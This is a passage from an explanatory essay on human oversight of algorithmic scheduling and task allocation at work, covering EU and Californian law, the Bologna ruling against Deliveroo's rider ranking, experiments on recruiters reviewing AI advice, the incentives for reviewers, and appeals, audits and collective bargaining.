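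EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The Commission has urged the others to act quickly (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Until they do, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

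| Law | Scheduling and assignment systems it covers | Effect of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those that decide alone, with significant effects | Exemption if meaningful; a duty for some automated decisions | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act | AI that allocates tasks by behaviour or personal traits, among others | Duty | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
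| Platform Work Directive | Those on digital platforms that make or support significant decisions | Duty | Four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Those that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions | Exemption if the reviewer meets three conditions | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

A reviewer who meets all these standards can still miss a harm caused by the rule itself rather than by any single decision. Until November 2020, the food delivery company Deliveroo let its Italian riders book their work sessions in advance. It ranked riders by a score that combined reliability with participation at peak times. Those with the highest scores could start booking at 11:00, while the others had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, as Fava (2021) explains in *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna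 in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo utilizzato*.

A rider might miss a Friday session because his daughter is ill. His reliability score would fall, and the next week he couldn't book until 15:00. By then other riders would have taken the Friday and Saturday evenings, so his score for peak-time participation would fall too. The week after that he would have to wait until 17:00, so he would lose work for several weeks because of one absence.

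A reviewer who checked Luca's file would find nothing wrong. Luca did miss the session, his score was calculated correctly, and he got the booking time that matched it. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to ask why riders were absent and compare those who had been ill with the rest. Restoring Luca's points would help him but leave every other rider with a sick child in the same position.

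Three trade unions challenged the system itself, and on 31 December 2020 the Court of Bologna ruled that it was discriminatory. According to *Frank, l'algoritmo, discrimina i rider*, the ranking penalised absences whatever their cause, including those of riders who were ill, had a disability or were caring for a sick child. It also penalised riders for striking. In Fassina's account of the ruling, the company's model favoured riders who were fully available and slowly pushed out those who weren't.

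According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale*, the court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 plus their legal costs, and to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Fernandez Sanchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, calls the decision the first European ruling to question how an algorithm managed workers.

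Deliveroo replied that it no longer used the system, and that the trial had not revealed "a single instance of demonstrable and actual discrimination" (All Global News' *Italian court rules against discriminatory Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*). Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* notes that the ruling concerned the system's potential to discriminate. It therefore doesn't establish how many riders lost work or how much work they lost. But a rule that treats illness like any other absence will predictably disadvantage people who are often ill. If the law had required a proven victim, riders would each have had to show which sessions they would otherwise have booked.

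Workers may not know there is a decision to appeal. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on online marketplaces who remain available while invitations from clients gradually stop. A lower search ranking may be the cause, but the freelancers never receive a refusal that they could ask someone to review.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official is blamed instead of whoever chose the algorithm.

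Employers can use the same defence. Amazon answered criticism of its staffing software partly by saying that managers made the final decisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the software's recommendations were reasonable. Green's argument is stronger on the limits of reviewers, which experiments have measured, than on whether human review makes bad systems seem legitimate. It is hard to know whether an employer would have dropped a bad system if it had had no reviewer to point to.

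One of these experiments tested whether people pay less attention when an AI is more accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so the correct answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or practically perfect. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy.

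The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI the recruiter received | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, which is strong evidence that an AI's accuracy affects how much attention people pay. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it is more precise to say that the weaker AI increased attention than that the better one reduced it.

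The evidence that this improved their decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the weaker AI did better, but the result was borderline statistically significant.

The 85% AI would also have scored more than ten points higher on its own than its reviewers did. They rejected too many good recommendations, and recruiters did not follow even the nearly perfect AI 15% of the time. However, the recruiters knew only what was in the applicants' files, whereas a ward manager can ask the nurse what happened.

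Reviewers may also have little financial reason to check carefully, a problem Bastani and Cachon analysed in a 2025 preprint, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. As an AI makes fewer mistakes, careful checking changes less, so an employer has to pay reviewers more to make it worth their while, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

A simplified example shows how fast the cost can grow. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort per shift and always reveals an error if there is one. The employer can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every shift that turns out to be right. If a share *p* of the draft shifts is wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of each bonus by *p*. She will check only if the bonus *B* satisfies

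$$p\,B \ge 0.50$$

The bonus must be at least $5 if 10% of shifts are wrong, and at least $50 if 1% are wrong. A $50 bonus comes to $4,750 a week for the ward's 95 shifts, nearly all of it for shifts that were right anyway. The employer may then prefer to accept the errors, or to use a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers alert.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment based only on the accuracy of the final result avoids this problem. Random spot checks don't help, because the reviewer will nearly always pass them without effort. They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for finding them. If the ward puts a known error into 5% of the draft shifts and pays $10 for each one the reviewer corrects, checking earns the reviewer an average of 50 cents per shift, however good the software is. The bonuses come to about $48 a week.

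Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones, and the ward would have to remove any they missed before publishing the roster. The errors must also have a known correct answer, such as a shift without a qualified leader, and a simple program can often find those anyway. A reviewer who caught every planted error in Deliveroo's bookings would still have approved the ranking.

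Bastani and Cachon assume that reviewers respond mainly to pay and effort. A ward manager who sees her nurses every day has other reasons to treat them well, but her sympathy doesn't give her more time to review schedules. A reviewer in a distant office who approves schedules for thousands of strangers is more like the reviewer in their model.

### Appeals, audits and bargaining

The argument against routine human approval applies less to appeals, because workers look for the errors themselves. They know when a shift conflicts with their lives and have a strong reason to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 shifts are wrong, and workers appeal half of those and 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer gets about 20 appeals, about half of them justified, whereas in a routine check only one shift in 50 would be wrong. By the formula above, the bonus needed to make careful checking worthwhile is $25 for routine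 checks but $1 for appeals.

Appeals fail when workers don't know about a decision, can't see what it was based on, or fear losing shifts if they complain. Temporary staff may be the least likely to appeal because they have the most to fear. An employer that takes a low number of complaints as proof that its system is fair could therefore be badly wrong.

An audit can find a harm that nobody has reported by comparing many decisions at once. Deliveroo could have compared the booking times of riders who had been ill with those of other riders. A hospital could check whether part-timers or nurses from ethnic minorities work more nights than colleagues with the same qualifications. Such audits need data on health or ethnicity, which European law restricts, so an employer may have to use anonymous surveys or let an outside body do the analysis.

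Audits also suit software agents that act many times between human checks. An agent filling a sick nurse's shift might message twelve colleagues in a minute, faster than a manager could approve each message. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that such agents need more than a human in the loop, and discuss auditing agents afterwards, monitoring them in real time and steering them as they work.

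Appeals and audits don't settle what the rule should be. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should review and approve the case before the agency may adopt the algorithm. In a company, a union or works council can play a similar role. The crews at Netherlands Railways negotiated limits on repetitive duties before the software made any schedules under the new rules, so crew members did not have to appeal against monotonous duties one at a time.

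Bargaining can also leave some workers worse off. A ward could vote every year to give parents Christmas off, over the objections of nurses without children. Many workers also have no union or works council. And some decisions do harm that can't be corrected afterwards. If software closes a courier's account, a successful appeal two weeks later may come too late for that month's rent. This is a good reason to require a person to decide before the account is closed, as the Platform Work Directive does.

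### What workers think of human and algorithmic decisions

Workers don't always prefer a human decision. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people online to read about a decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two as about equally fair and trustworthy for assigning work and scheduling shifts, but rated the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy for hiring and evaluating workers, which they thought required human skills.

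Even where participants rated managers and algorithms the same, their reasons differed. They trusted managers because of their authority, and algorithms because they seemed efficient and objective. But they were judging short stories about someone else's schedule.

The Alibaba warehouse workers, who were affected by the result, thought the machine was fairer. But in laboratory studies and a large experiment within an organisation, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020, *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*) found that people considered personnel decisions by algorithms less fair than the same decisions by humans, because they thought the algorithms ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure.

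In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Americans said AI would be better than people at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% said it would be worse. Yet 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision.

For scheduling, the most useful evidence comes from health care. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, interviewed three health workers in depth, then tested the findings by asking a larger group about hypothetical conflicts. In general, the workers thought a fair schedule was an equal one. But when two colleagues wanted the same day off, they thought the two should discuss whose need was greater. A solver could therefore divide weekends equally and, if two nurses wanted the same Saturday off, one of them for a sister's wedding, let them decide who gets it.
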